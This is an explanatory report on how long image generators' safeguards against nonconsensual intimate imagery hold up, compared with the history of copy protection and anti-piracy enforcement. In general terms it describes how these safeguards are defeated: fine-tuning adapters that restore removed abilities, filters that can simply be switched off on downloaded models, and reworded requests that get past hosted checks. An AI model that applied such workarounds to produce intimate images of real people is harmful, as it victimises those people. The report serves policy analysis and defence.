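# How durable are image generators' safeguards against nonconsensual intimate imagery?

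## What are nonconsensual intimate images, and what safeguards do image generators carry?

Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real, identifiable adult made or shared without that person's consent. The term is older than generative AI and includes ordinary photographs, such as those a former partner posts online, but this report mostly concerns AI-generated images. Companies that build image generators try to prevent this use by keeping nudity out of training data, refusing requests, screening finished images and embedding hidden identifying signals in them. How long these safeguards keep working depends a good deal on where they run and who controls the computer they run on.

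### The term and its neighbours

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes NCII from child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which depicts the sexual abuse of a child. An image counts as NCII only if it shows a real, recognisable person who has not consented. These conditions don't apply to CSAM, since a child cannot consent and some legal definitions include images of entirely invented children. The same app can therefore produce CSAM when a sixteen-year-old uses it to undress a photograph of a classmate, and NCII when an adult does the same to a colleague.

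Nonconsensual intimate images are hard to distinguish from consensual adult imagery because the same nude picture can be harmless or abusive depending on whether the person shown agreed to it, which the image itself doesn't reveal. Generators cannot check for consent, so companies check for any nudity, sexual pictures of recognisable people, or edits that remove the clothing from someone in an uploaded photograph. Each of these checks blocks some harmless work and misses some abuse. Recognisability is also hard to define. Mai and colleagues note that official guidance does not specify how close a likeness must be, and that a tattoo or a skin mark might identify someone whose face is hidden.

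Press reports often call these images "deepfake pornography". *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports activists' objection that the word "pornography" falsely implies consent. The narrower term "nudification" means using an image tool to remove or alter a person's clothing in an ordinary photo.

### How a generator works, and what an adapter changes

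Many image generators, including most downloadable ones, are diffusion models. The developer gathers a very large set of captioned pictures. Software adds random noise to a picture, in amounts ranging from slight to enough to hide the picture completely, and a neural network predicts that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce the error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction, $x_t$ the noisy picture, $t$ the amount of noise and $c$ the caption. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, using the user's request in place of the caption.

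The trained network can combine things that never appeared together in its training images. This ability makes it useful, but it also means that a model trained on images of nude strangers and clothed celebrities may be able to produce a nude image of a celebrity.

Editing models take an existing photograph and redraw all or part of it. This matters for NCII because an edited photograph usually keeps the person in it recognisable, whereas an image generated from text alone may not show a real person.

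Fine-tuning is further training that changes what an existing model can or will produce. A popular form that takes little computing power is the adapter, often called a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation). The method freezes a large table of weights $W$ and learns two thin tables whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers; with a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 16,000. These fit in a small file that specialises the base model in a drawing style, a product or a particular face. Mai and colleagues note that people can train an adapter on a few images with consumer hardware and share it separately from the base model. So even if a developer releases a model that draws no particular private person well, a stranger can later add that ability with an adapter.

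A safeguard's durability depends on who holds the model's weights. A hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, and users only send requests and receive images, whereas anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

### The safeguards, in the order they act

Developers can filter the training data, using classifiers to find and discard pictures that contain nudity, so that the model never learns to draw it well. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a statement by Black Forest Labs, a German developer of open-weight image models, describes filtering out several categories of nude and pornographic material, with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known CSAM. Filtering leaves no separate component for a user to remove. But *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that enough fine-tuning can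 always teach the missing ability to a model whose weights are available, though the person doing it has to find the data and pay for the computing.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove an ability from a finished model. Black Forest Labs describes several rounds of it, aimed at both written requests and uploaded photographs. Kamachee and colleagues consider most current unlearning methods brittle, though they describe newer ones that resist retraining for longer.

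Refusals and filters act while the model is in use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a typical arrangement for a hosted model. A language model reads each request before the image generator receives it and refuses those that break the rules. A separate monitor then checks the text and any uploaded picture, and later checks the finished image before the user sees it. A jailbreak is a request worded so that it gets past a safeguard. When the company finds one, it can change its checks for every user at once, because all requests pass through its servers.

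An open-weight developer can't see how people use its model once they download it. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its downloadable models, but the filters are separate programs, and whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. Kamachee and colleagues consider such filters worth supplying but weak protection on their own.

A watermark is a signal hidden in an image that shows which system made it. It does not prevent the image from being made, but it can help investigators afterwards. OpenAI embeds a watermark in its images using Google DeepMind's SynthID, and also attaches signed metadata, a record of origin that travels with the file. Mai and colleagues give the example of police who find a watermarked image on a seized device. The watermark shows which model produced the image, which can help police tell whether someone made it or downloaded it. Mai and colleagues find the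 research mixed on whether a watermark built into an open-weight model survives fine-tuning.

The last safeguard is the licence. Black Forest Labs releases its most capable open-weight models under licences that forbid unlawful use and require filters, and it calls those licences enforceable. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms effectively unenforceable once the weights are released. Both seem right, but about different users. A company can send a takedown request to a business that breaks a licence in public, as Black Forest Labs says it does, but it won't hear about someone who breaks one privately on their own computer.

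| Safeguard | Where it runs | Who can switch it off on a hosted model | Who can switch it off on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | In the developer's data preparation | The company, by retraining | Nobody directly; fine-tuning can restore the ability |
| Unlearning | In the weights | The company | Nobody directly; fine-tuning can restore the ability |
| Refusal by a separate check | On the server or computer that takes the request | The company | Whoever runs the copy |
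| Filters | Around the model, before and after generation | The company | Whoever runs the copy |
| Watermark | In the generating software, sometimes in the weights | The company, though anyone holding the image can try to remove the mark | Whoever runs the copy, more easily if the mark is not in the weights |
| Licence terms | Nowhere; they are a legal promise | The company sets them and can close accounts | Anyone can ignore them, at some legal risk |

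### From developer to platform

All of these are generator-side safeguards, meaning they belong to the model or to the service that runs it. Kamachee and colleagues describe the other parties involved when a model is open-weight. A developer publishes the weights through a model distributor, a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai where people upload and download models and adapters. Modifiers fine-tune a copy and upload the result, which other modifiers may alter again. Operators build services on these variants so that users can generate images without doing the technical work. Users with some technical skill can instead run the model at home. The finished image may then go to a platform, the site or app where people share it. Kamachee and colleagues call developers and distributors the critical bottlenecks because there are few of them and many users.

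Hosted models compress most of that chain into a single company, which is the main reason their safeguards are easier to maintain.

Ding and colleagues look more broadly, at eleven kinds of technology. Besides datasets, models and user interfaces, they include app stores, search engines, advertising platforms, payment processors and the communities where people learn the techniques. Several of these have nothing to do with building image models, and no change to a model would affect them.

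It is hard to measure how much nonconsensual intimate imagery is made with open-weight models. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from an anonymous forum where people request and exchange such material, and identified 24,105 items. They used a commercial detector to guess which model had produced each fully generated image or video. The most common models were all open-weight. These guesses are uncertain, and a forum with its own technical experts probably uses downloadable models more than the public does.

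### Four kinds of user

Casual users, often teenagers, make images with whatever app or chatbot is at hand, and have no technical skill and little patience. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 8% had made AI-generated sexual content, including 11% of boys and 4% of girls. A 17-year-old boy said there were "no hurdles or anything you have to jump over". The survey's definition includes content showing invented people or the teenagers themselves, so the 8% figure is not a rate of abuse.

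Other estimates are far higher. In *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, Steel (2026) surveyed 557 Americans of the same ages, a sample also meant to be nationally representative. The survey found that 55.3% had created at least one image with nudification tools, and 36.3% reported that someone had made such an image of them without consent. By contrast, *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, put direct victims at 6% of teenagers. Steel's questions also covered consensual use, which may explain part of the gap in creation but cannot explain the gap in victimisation. The lower figures seem safer to rely on.

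Many casual users are adults. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a survey by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which 3.2% admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes of someone without permission. Creators most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, and sharers most often said they did it for fun, though 22% of creators said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which about 8% of 6,109 respondents reported doing something similar. Both figures are self-reported, and the earlier survey counted any digitally altered image, whether or not it was made with AI.

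A persistent user is more determined but starts with no more skill. After a refusal, this person rewords the request, tries another tool or asks somebody else to make the image. The forum that Cui and colleagues studied depends largely on such people, who post a photograph and wait for a volunteer. Some of them learn to make the images themselves. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) examined 282,154 comments on an anonymous forum and linked 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer became a creator to "educators", members who share guides and help with problems.

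Skilled users can run and fine-tune models themselves. There are few of them, but they produce a lot. The most prolific member in Cui and colleagues' data posted 780 items. Skilled users also make adapters that others can reuse, and Medeiros and colleagues counted 156 of these circulating on the forum, aimed at 141 female celebrities.

Commercial operators sell casual users access to what skilled users can do themselves. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 commercial nudification apps on a mainstream discussion site, and Mai and colleagues cite an estimate that such websites receive more than 40 million visitors a month. Operators have the money and incentive to restore their service when a safeguard breaks it. Unlike hobbyists, they also need customers to find and pay them.

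### Who appears in the images

In Cui and colleagues' forum data, 55.8% of targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. That comparison needs some care because the earlier work looked at places where celebrities were bound to dominate, including a site that allowed no one else. The 55.8% is also a share of images and videos, so one person who appears in fifty of them counts fifty times. The automated sorting may also have counted some invented people as non-celebrities, since it did not check that each face belonged to a real person.

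There has probably been a real shift toward targeting non-celebrities, even if it is smaller than the two numbers suggest. Building an adapter for one person used to take about 20 clear photographs, which made celebrities easier targets. Current editing tools need only one. On the forum, requests for images of non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities nearly three to one. Reports from schools also support this, with Medeiros and colleagues citing incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes within a year. Those images are CSAM, but nudification tools of the same general kind produce them.

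In most studies, the targets are overwhelmingly women and girls. Cui and colleagues examined adapters for making explicit images of named celebrities and found that 98.6% depicted women. In the survey that Hedrih reports, however, people who admitted sharing such images more often named men (56%) than women (41%) as the subjects. Jokes among male friends might explain some of that, but this is a guess.

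### What durability means

Durability here means how much time, skill and money it takes to defeat a safeguard, and how many others can benefit once one person succeeds. Developers usually discuss the first of these. Black Forest Labs expects its built-in measures to increase the expertise, data and computing power an abuser needs, but acknowledges that its tests could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning.

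How easily a workaround spreads can matter more than how hard it is to create. If a skilled person spends two weeks restoring a lost ability to an open-weight model and then uploads the altered copy, the next thousand people can simply download it, or use it through a website if an operator hosts it. The developer cannot recall the copies. A jailbreak for a hosted model can spread just as fast, but the company may be able to block it for everyone.

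A safeguard can also work perfectly and still prevent very little if the people it blocks switch to a less protected tool. This substitution is most likely when another tool is easy to find online, and how much it matters depends on how many casual users give up after the first refusal instead of looking for another app.

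## How was copy protection broken, and what reduced piracy anyway?

Record companies, film studios and game publishers have spent decades trying to keep safeguards working on computers that belong to other people. Their main tool has been digital rights management (DRM), technical locks that restrict how a buyer can use or copy digital content. Most of these locks failed to stop copying, but other measures did reduce piracy, and economists have measured some of those effects.

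DRM has a basic weakness that better engineering can't remove. Ordinary encryption protects a message from outsiders who lack the key, but DRM on a film disc has to let customers watch the film while stopping those same customers from copying it. To show the film, the customer's player needs the encrypted data, the key and the decryption procedure. The manufacturer can hide the key inside the player, but the customer owns the player and can examine it for as long as they like.

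A break in copy protection does more damage if it helps attackers with the next break. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002), written at Microsoft, calls a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if knowledge gained from one player opens every other player of the same class. In a strong system, an attacker has to start again with each player.

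### Four locks that failed

The film and electronics industries introduced the Content Scramble System (CSS) with the DVD in 1996. Studios scrambled the film on each disc, and a licensing body gave the secrets needed to unscramble it only to manufacturers who promised that their players would not make copies. In October 1999 a small group of programmers, including the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen, released a program that unscrambled the discs. The designers had left no practical way to revoke the compromised keys, because millions of discs and players already in use depended on the same scheme. Biddle and colleagues treat CSS as the model of a weak system, noting that the code spread across websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such programs.

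DVDs nevertheless sold far better than the industry had expected. CSS also kept some legal value, since a company still needed a licence to build a player and the licence forbade copying. In 2009 a US court stopped RealNetworks, a well-known American software company, from selling a program that copied DVDs to a hard disk, although free programs that did the same thing were easy to find by then.

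The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of record, electronics and technology companies, planned instead to hide a watermark in recorded music and have players refuse any marked song that the listener had no permission to play. Watermarks on AI images, by contrast, mainly record where an image came from. In September 2000 the consortium invited the public to try to remove four candidate watermarks from sample recordings and offered a prize of up to $10,000. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, reported that it had defeated all four. The consortium disputed this, and the recording industry warned the researchers in a letter that they could face legal trouble if they published. They withdrew their paper from one conference and presented it at another in August 2001. By then the consortium had stopped work without agreeing on a watermark.

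Biddle and colleagues thought that watermarking schemes would fail even if the law required them. Customers have no reason to prefer a player that checks for watermarks, because it is less useful than one that doesn't. Most schemes also put the secret for reading the watermark into every player, the same weakness that CSS had. If manufacturers built the check into hardware, Biddle and colleagues expected attackers to defeat it within days, far short of the years that customers would expect the hardware to last.

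Music on an ordinary CD is unencrypted so that players from the 1980s can play it. Sony BMG, then one of the largest record companies, therefore added software to about 22 million discs that restricted copying once a customer put the disc into a Windows computer. In October 2005 the security researcher Mark Russinovich revealed that one of the two programs in use hid itself from the computer's owner. That program also turned out to leave the computer open to attack. Sony BMG recalled millions of discs and settled lawsuits brought by customers and state governments. The software harmed only people who had paid for the music, because anyone who downloaded the same album illegally never encountered it.

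The designers of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protected high-definition discs from 2006, had learned from CSS and made keys revocable. They gave different players different keys, so if a key leaked, the administrators could make future discs that the compromised player couldn't unlock but others could. Attackers had working keys by the end of 2006. The administrators revoked them in April 2007, and owners of the affected software had to install an update. A replacement key was circulating online before the first discs that excluded the old one reached the shops.

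Revocation cannot protect discs that people have already bought, and administrators can revoke a key only once they know which one has leaked. Revocation also doesn't affect an unlocked copy of a film, which no longer has a lock to update.

### The darknet argument

Biddle and colleagues turned this experience into a general argument. They used the word "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copies, from file-sharing programs to discs that friends hand to each other. (The word now usually means hidden parts of the internet, which is not what they had in mind.) They made three assumptions:

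1. Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed item in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy an item if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

If all three hold, somebody extracts a copy and shares it, and the recipients share it in turn. People who couldn't break the lock themselves then receive a copy without one. To prevent this, the lock's designer has to stop every skilled buyer.

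Simple arithmetic, not in the paper, shows how hard this is. If each of $N$ buyers independently has a chance $p$ of extracting a copy, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$. With a million buyers and a one in 100,000 chance for each, a leak is practically certain. Cutting each buyer's chance tenfold still leaves a 63% chance of a leak. Real buyers aren't independent, and skilled ones often work together, which makes the designer's task harder.

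Felten gave the argument its best-known summary, "break once, infringe anywhere", in *DarkNet* (2002), on the blog Freedom to Tinker. The phrase means that a single unlocked film can reach everyone, even if breaking one player doesn't help with breaking any other, so it makes a different point from "break once, break everywhere". Felten added that independent security experts had held this view for years, and that the paper drew attention partly because the engineers worked for Microsoft, which had supported DRM. *Microsoft examines the Darknet* (2002), a news report on the workshop where the engineers presented the paper, also found little new in it.

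The first assumption has held up well for products that companies deliver to customers in full. Biddle and colleagues wrote that attackers had broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to 2002, and attackers later broke AACS too. But the assumption includes no estimate of how soon a system will be broken. Biddle and colleagues reported that existing DRM systems typically lasted months or years, although few people wanted the protected content and most of it was also available unprotected. They also limited their argument to goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and excluded military and business secrets.

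The second assumption is too strong if it means that anyone who can get a free copy will take it. The success of DVDs after 1999 is one reason to doubt that. People who take copies also don't necessarily supply them. Measurements of Gnutella, an early file-sharing network that appeared to have no centre, showed that a tiny fraction of its computers provided most of the files. Many people had slow connections and didn't want to give up bandwidth, and those who shared files risked legal action.

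Connections are much faster than in 2002, so the third assumption is safer than it was, but people also have to find the copy. Biddle and colleagues list five things a darknet needs: a source of new items, a way to transmit them, devices that play them, storage and a way to search. Lawyers had been most successful against search. Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, kept its files on users' computers but ran a central index, and courts ordered it to remove copyrighted songs from that index. As the selection shrank, users left and took their files with them, which shrank it further.

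This makes the argument more qualified than Felten's slogan. Biddle and colleagues accept that even a weak lock would be highly effective if people shared copies only within small, isolated groups of friends, because somebody in each group would have to break it again. A sophisticated lock would be useless if copies reached every interested person instantly. Real networks fall in between, so how much a broken lock matters depends on how quickly and easily copies spread, and the engineers called for research to measure this.

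### A lock that needs to last only weeks

Video games tend to earn much of their revenue soon after release, so even delaying piracy is valuable to publishers. Many buy software from the company Denuvo that makes a game's copy protection harder to tamper with. They can profit from it even if they expect someone to defeat it eventually.

William Volckmann of the Institute for Private Capital estimated how much the delay is worth. His sample, described in WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), was 86 games with Denuvo protection released on Steam, a large online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and December 2022. Pirates had cracked the games at different times, so he could compare how revenue changed after early and late cracks. He used Steam user reviews and player counts in place of sales figures, according to Slashdot's *The True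 Cost of Game Piracy*.

A game cracked in its release week lost about 20% of the total revenue it would have earned had its protection held. A crack after six weeks cost about 5%, and one after twelve weeks cost almost nothing. On these estimates, protection that holds for six weeks saves a publisher about 15% of a game's revenue compared with a crack in the first week. The study's abstract, quoted in The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds*, puts the revenue that Denuvo protects at a mean of 15% and a median of 20%.

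Crackers might target the most popular games first, which would distort the comparison. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports that neither price nor user ratings explained how quickly a game was cracked. This eases the concern, but other differences between the games could still matter, and reviews are an imperfect guide to sales. Every game in the sample used Denuvo, so the study also can't show how many customers stayed away because they dislike it. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove the protection after twelve weeks with minimal losses, and might win back some of those customers.

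Denuvo has become much less durable since his data ended. For years pirates mostly had to defeat it game by game, which takes rare skill. In late 2025 they developed a workaround they could reuse across games, so Denuvo went from a strong system, in the engineers' sense, to a weak one. According to a forum thread quoted by GamingOnLinux (2026), every game protected only by Denuvo had been broken by 26 April 2026, except virtual-reality titles. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* gives the same account.

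New releases have also been cracked quickly. *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* was reportedly cracked within hours of its launch (Techopedia, 2026). In September, pirates cracked six Denuvo games in 24 hours. Corsetti suggested in *Mortal Kombat is 1 of 6 Denuvo games cracked in 24 hours* (2026) that publishers might stop paying for the protection unless the company found a countermeasure. By Volckmann's estimates, a game cracked this quickly loses about a fifth of its revenue. The loss may be smaller when only the workaround is available, because players have to give a stranger's software deep access to their computers and some refuse.

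In one response, Denuvo and the publisher 2K reportedly made several games contact a server every 14 days. Tom's Hardware explains that the shared workaround can't imitate the server's reply, although a full crack of an individual game could still remove the check. Pirates therefore have to crack each of those games individually again, which is slow and takes skill. The check may also lock out legitimate players when they travel, when their connection fails or when Denuvo's servers have a problem.

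Denuvo also sued an anonymous cracker in California in September 2026, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026). It asked for damages and an order covering future games as well as past ones. The cracker replied on a forum that everything would "continue as normal". Later that month, however, the group behind the reusable workaround shut down after a member cited legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands* (2026). Legal threats may deter a handful of experts more effectively than millions of downloaders, but they don't remove the copies already online.

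### Keeping the product on a server, or making it easier to buy

Denuvo's online check moves a small part of the copy protection off the customer's computer. Many games go further and run essential features, such as matches against other people, on the publisher's servers. Corsetti notes that such features may not work in a cracked copy. These games are an exception to the darknet argument because the publisher never gives customers the whole product.

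Streaming a film gives much less protection, since the whole film eventually reaches the customer's screen. Biddle and colleagues had already noticed this with cable and satellite television. Operators could control who received a channel by changing the broadcast keys every few seconds, but they had little control over what paying subscribers recorded. Today's streaming services encrypt their films, but pirated copies still circulate.

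Streaming's larger effect was probably to make the legal product more convenient. Biddle and colleagues had argued that a song sold without DRM is as useful as a pirated one but a locked song is less useful, so stronger locks can push customers towards piracy. They advised sellers to compete on convenience and low cost. Apple removed DRM from iTunes songs in 2009, and subscription services then offered large catalogues for a monthly fee. Worldwide revenue from recorded music had halved in the ten years after Napster appeared in 1999, and it began to grow again in the mid-2010s as subscriptions spread. Smartphones and faster connections also changed how people listened, so we can't credit streaming with all of that growth. But the earlier research that Sivan, Smith and Telang review in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?* (2019) generally found that legal digital channels can draw people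 away from piracy.

### Matching uploads against known works

Automated copyright matching works on the sites where people share copies and doesn't alter the original file. YouTube introduced the best-known system, Content ID, in 2007. A film studio or record company supplies a reference copy, and software reduces it to a compact description of its sound and pictures. The system compares every new upload with these descriptions, which lets it recognise a clip even if someone has shortened or recompressed it. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, leave it up and collect viewing statistics, or take the advertising revenue. Many choose the revenue, so they earn money from some unauthorised copies.

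Someone who removes a film's copy protection may still be unable to keep it on YouTube for long, because YouTube checks uploads against reference copies of registered works. The system can't recognise a work that nobody has registered. It also can't tell whether an uploader has a licence or is quoting the work lawfully, so YouTube lets uploaders dispute a match. The number of matches doesn't show how many sales the system saved, because it covers only the sites that run it and some uploaders and viewers will have gone elsewhere. The evidence that it reduced piracy overall is therefore weaker than the evidence for the search and blocking measures below.

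Takedown notices require more work because somebody has to find and report each copy, and the same film can reappear at a new address the next day. In January 2016, Google handled more than 68 million copyright removal notices covering nearly 75,000 domains.

### Making pirated copies harder to find

In 2012, Google also began taking valid notices into account when ranking search results. The Technology Policy Institute's *Google, Search Ranking, and the Fight Against Piracy* describes a later change that pushed frequently reported sites further down. Critics doubted this would achieve much, since someone who wants a free film can click through a few more pages.

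Sivan and colleagues tested that objection with a randomised experiment. They recruited participants from a panel of the general US population and asked each to choose one of 50 films and find it online with a search engine the researchers had built. Each participant received a $20 prepaid card and could keep whatever they didn't spend. One group saw ordinary search results. For the second, the researchers put legal sources in the top three places on each of ten pages and removed all pirate links from the first page. For the third, they did the reverse, promoting pirate sources and removing legal ones from the first page.

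The final analysis included 196 people. Among those shown ordinary search results, 80% obtained the film legally, compared with 94% when legal links were promoted and 57% when pirate links were promoted. Participants could still find the less prominent option on later pages.

Among people whose first search terms suggested that they wanted a pirated copy, 4 of 12 bought the film legally when they saw ordinary results, compared with 15 of 17 when the results promoted legal links. These groups are very small, but a second experiment, with 234 college-age people, found the same pattern. None of the 13 such people who saw ordinary results bought legally, while 4 of 14 did when the researchers changed only the top three results on the first page, and 10 of 14 did under the full treatment. Across all participants in that experiment, the share who bought legally was 62% with ordinary results, 76%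 with the top three changed, and 92% under the full treatment.

The experiment measured one choice on an unfamiliar search engine, not habits over months. People may also spend a gift card more freely than their own money, which would raise legal purchases in every group but wouldn't explain the differences between groups. Carnegie Mellon's research initiative, which ran the study, receives unrestricted gifts from the American film industry's trade association. Sivan and colleagues state that the association had no oversight or editorial control.

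Sales data also support this. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) summarises a study of e-books by Imke Reimers. Publishers had hired a company to get pirated copies removed from websites and search results, and sales of the protected titles rose by 15%. Because the company did both, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of search removal.

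### Blocking one site, and blocking many

Danaher and colleagues' own study mainly concerns court orders that made British internet providers block access to piracy sites. The films stay online despite a block, and people can still reach them by visiting another site or by using a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a connection appear to come from another country.

British courts ordered blocks on The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site, in 2012, on 19 video sites in 2013, and on another 53 in 2014. The researchers obtained browsing records from a company that pays people to let it track their internet use. These covered 24,620 individuals for the 2014 blocks, but only averages for ten groups of users for the earlier ones. Because every user faced the same blocks, the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison, so they checked whether people who had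 used the blocked sites heavily changed their behaviour more than people who had rarely visited them. This method, a form of difference-in-differences analysis, removes the effect of general trends such as the growth of Netflix, provided that heavy and light users would have changed in the same way without the blocks.

Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase legal viewing. Its users went to other piracy sites and to VPNs. But after the 2013 and 2014 waves of blocking, total piracy fell among affected users, and their visits to paid streaming services rose by 7% to 12%. The 2014 blocks also led to new paid subscriptions.

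The heaviest users of the blocked sites show the difference most clearly. These are their average monthly visits before and after each wave:

| Type of site | The Pirate Bay, 2012 | 19 sites, 2013 | 53 sites, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | 231.2 → 11.7 | 51.5 → 5.0 | 84.7 → 15.6 |
| Other piracy sites | 95.6 → 114.6 | 14.9 → 9.4 | 179.2 → 62.1 |
| VPN services | 0.6 → 1.7 | 0.1 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
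| Paid streaming | 2.7 → 2.0 | 3.9 → 6.8 | 1.0 → 3.2 |

These are raw averages, and the heaviest group in 2014 has only 122 people, so the statistical estimates deserve more weight. In the 2012 column, the heaviest users made about 220 fewer visits a month to The Pirate Bay and only 19 more to other piracy sites, so their visits didn't simply move. They may have downloaded less, or they may have downloaded more on each visit, but the browsing records don't show which.

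Danaher and colleagues attribute the contrast to the effort of replacing blocked sites. A person who loses one favourite site probably knows another, but someone who loses twenty has to find an unfamiliar site, work out how to use it and risk malicious software, which makes a legal subscription more attractive. Wider blocking might also have convinced people that the authorities had become serious.

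Studies of other enforcement efforts mostly fit this explanation. Megaupload held a vast store of mostly pirated files, and when the authorities shut it down, links on many other sites stopped working. Digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5% afterwards, although a separate study found that smaller films lost cinema revenue. Kino.to, a German site, only linked to files stored elsewhere. After it closed, new linking sites appeared and legal viewing did not increase. In the Netherlands, internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, and this produced no lasting fall in piracy.

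Smith and Telang worked on both the search experiment and the British blocking study, so much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. It is somewhat reassuring that they found the 2012 block did not increase legal viewing, since the film industry would have preferred a different result.

It is less certain how long such effects last. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports that a later study also found an increase in legal viewing, but that this line of research covers only a few months after each block. Danaher, the study's lead author, accepts that some people may return to piracy. After a Swedish law made it easier to take individual pirates to court, music sales rose by 36% for six months, but returned to their earlier level once enforcement became lax.

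## How far does the comparison with copy protection carry over?

Someone who downloads an image model is in much the same position as the owner of a DVD player. Both have the whole protected system at home and can study or change it without anyone noticing, so what copy protection teaches about how well safeguards hold up carries over fairly well. It is less useful for predicting what happens after a safeguard is broken, because a leaked film is ready to watch, whereas somebody still has to make each image of a particular person.

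### Matching the parts

A downloaded model is like a DVD player in its buyer's hands, except that the player contained a secret key that its designers tried to hide. An open-weight model contains no hidden key, and its user can simply leave the supplied filter off. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, add that users can undo a model's built-in refusals by accident while altering its weights for some other purpose. They are writing mainly about text models, but image models have the same weakness. People did not unscramble DVDs by accident, so the history of copy protection may make these safeguards look more durable than they are.

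*OML* (2024) proposes a way for people to run a model on their own computers while the model's owner keeps control over how they use it. This is close to the original aim of DRM, and it would probably have the same basic problem, because the user's computer has to be able to run the model.

A hosted model is like a streaming server, but even more like an online game, because the customer never receives the whole product. The user receives only the finished image, which the company can't take back. Henderson and Lemley note that a host can also monitor accounts and close those that misuse the model, though this means looking at customers' private requests. A host loses some of its advantage if it lets customers fine-tune the model, because they can then weaken its safeguards without having the weights.

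In 2022, OpenAI offered its image generator DALL-E 2 only as a hosted service, and a few months later Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0. Both came with filters. Kamachee and colleagues report that researchers got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but they know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make such images of particular people. Altered versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for doing so. But the models also differed in their training data. OpenAI had filtered sexual images out of its data, while Stable Diffusion's contained a substantial amount of them.

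An altered model shared online is like a cracked copy, with no safeguard left for the developer to update. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists the inability to withdraw open-weight models as a separate risk. Licence terms don't reliably follow the copy. Henderson and Lemley explain that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences.

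Even a developer's own correction may come too late. Kamachee and colleagues describe a large public set of training images in which a researcher found CSAM in December 2023. Its maintainers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but by then developers had used the original to train popular models that people still use.

A safeguard inside an open-weight model is vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere", a term Biddle and colleagues applied to DRM. Every copy of the model has identical weights, so an alteration that works on one works on all. Transferring the alteration to a different model is harder because attackers usually have to repeat the training, although they can reuse the pictures they collected.

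### What leaks, and whom it supplies

One leaked copy of a film supplies everyone who wants to see it. An altered model spreads the same way, but it gives recipients the ability to make images, which they still have to use on somebody. A student who wants a nude image of a classmate won't find one in an online archive unless someone has already targeted her.

Images of celebrities are more like films. Biddle and colleagues expected that even in small networks of friends, a few members with large collections could meet nearly everyone's requests for the top twenty films or songs. Similarly, a few prolific creators can meet much of the demand for images of a famous actress. They can't do this for private individuals, because only a handful of people want images of any one of them.

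For this reason, discouraging casual users matters much more here than in copy protection, where one successful cracker can supply copies to 99 others who were stopped. If a barrier stops 99 out of 100 people from turning photographs of people they know into nude images, up to 99 people avoid being victimized. The gain is smaller in practice because some of those discouraged may ask a volunteer on a forum to make the image, but each request still takes effort from two people.

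Sharing adds to the harm, and here the comparison with copy protection is less encouraging. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that schoolchildren carry files between their family and their school, which gives separate groups of friends access to one another's collections. They found it hard to imagine how anyone could observe this sharing if people exchanged files only with friends. An abusive image can probably spread through a school the same way, without ever appearing on a public site.

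### An ability that isn't there

A DVD contains the whole film in scrambled form, and the right key unscrambles it. If a developer has thoroughly removed nudity from a model's training data, the model contains nothing comparable to unlock, and it could gain the ability to generate nudity only through further training.

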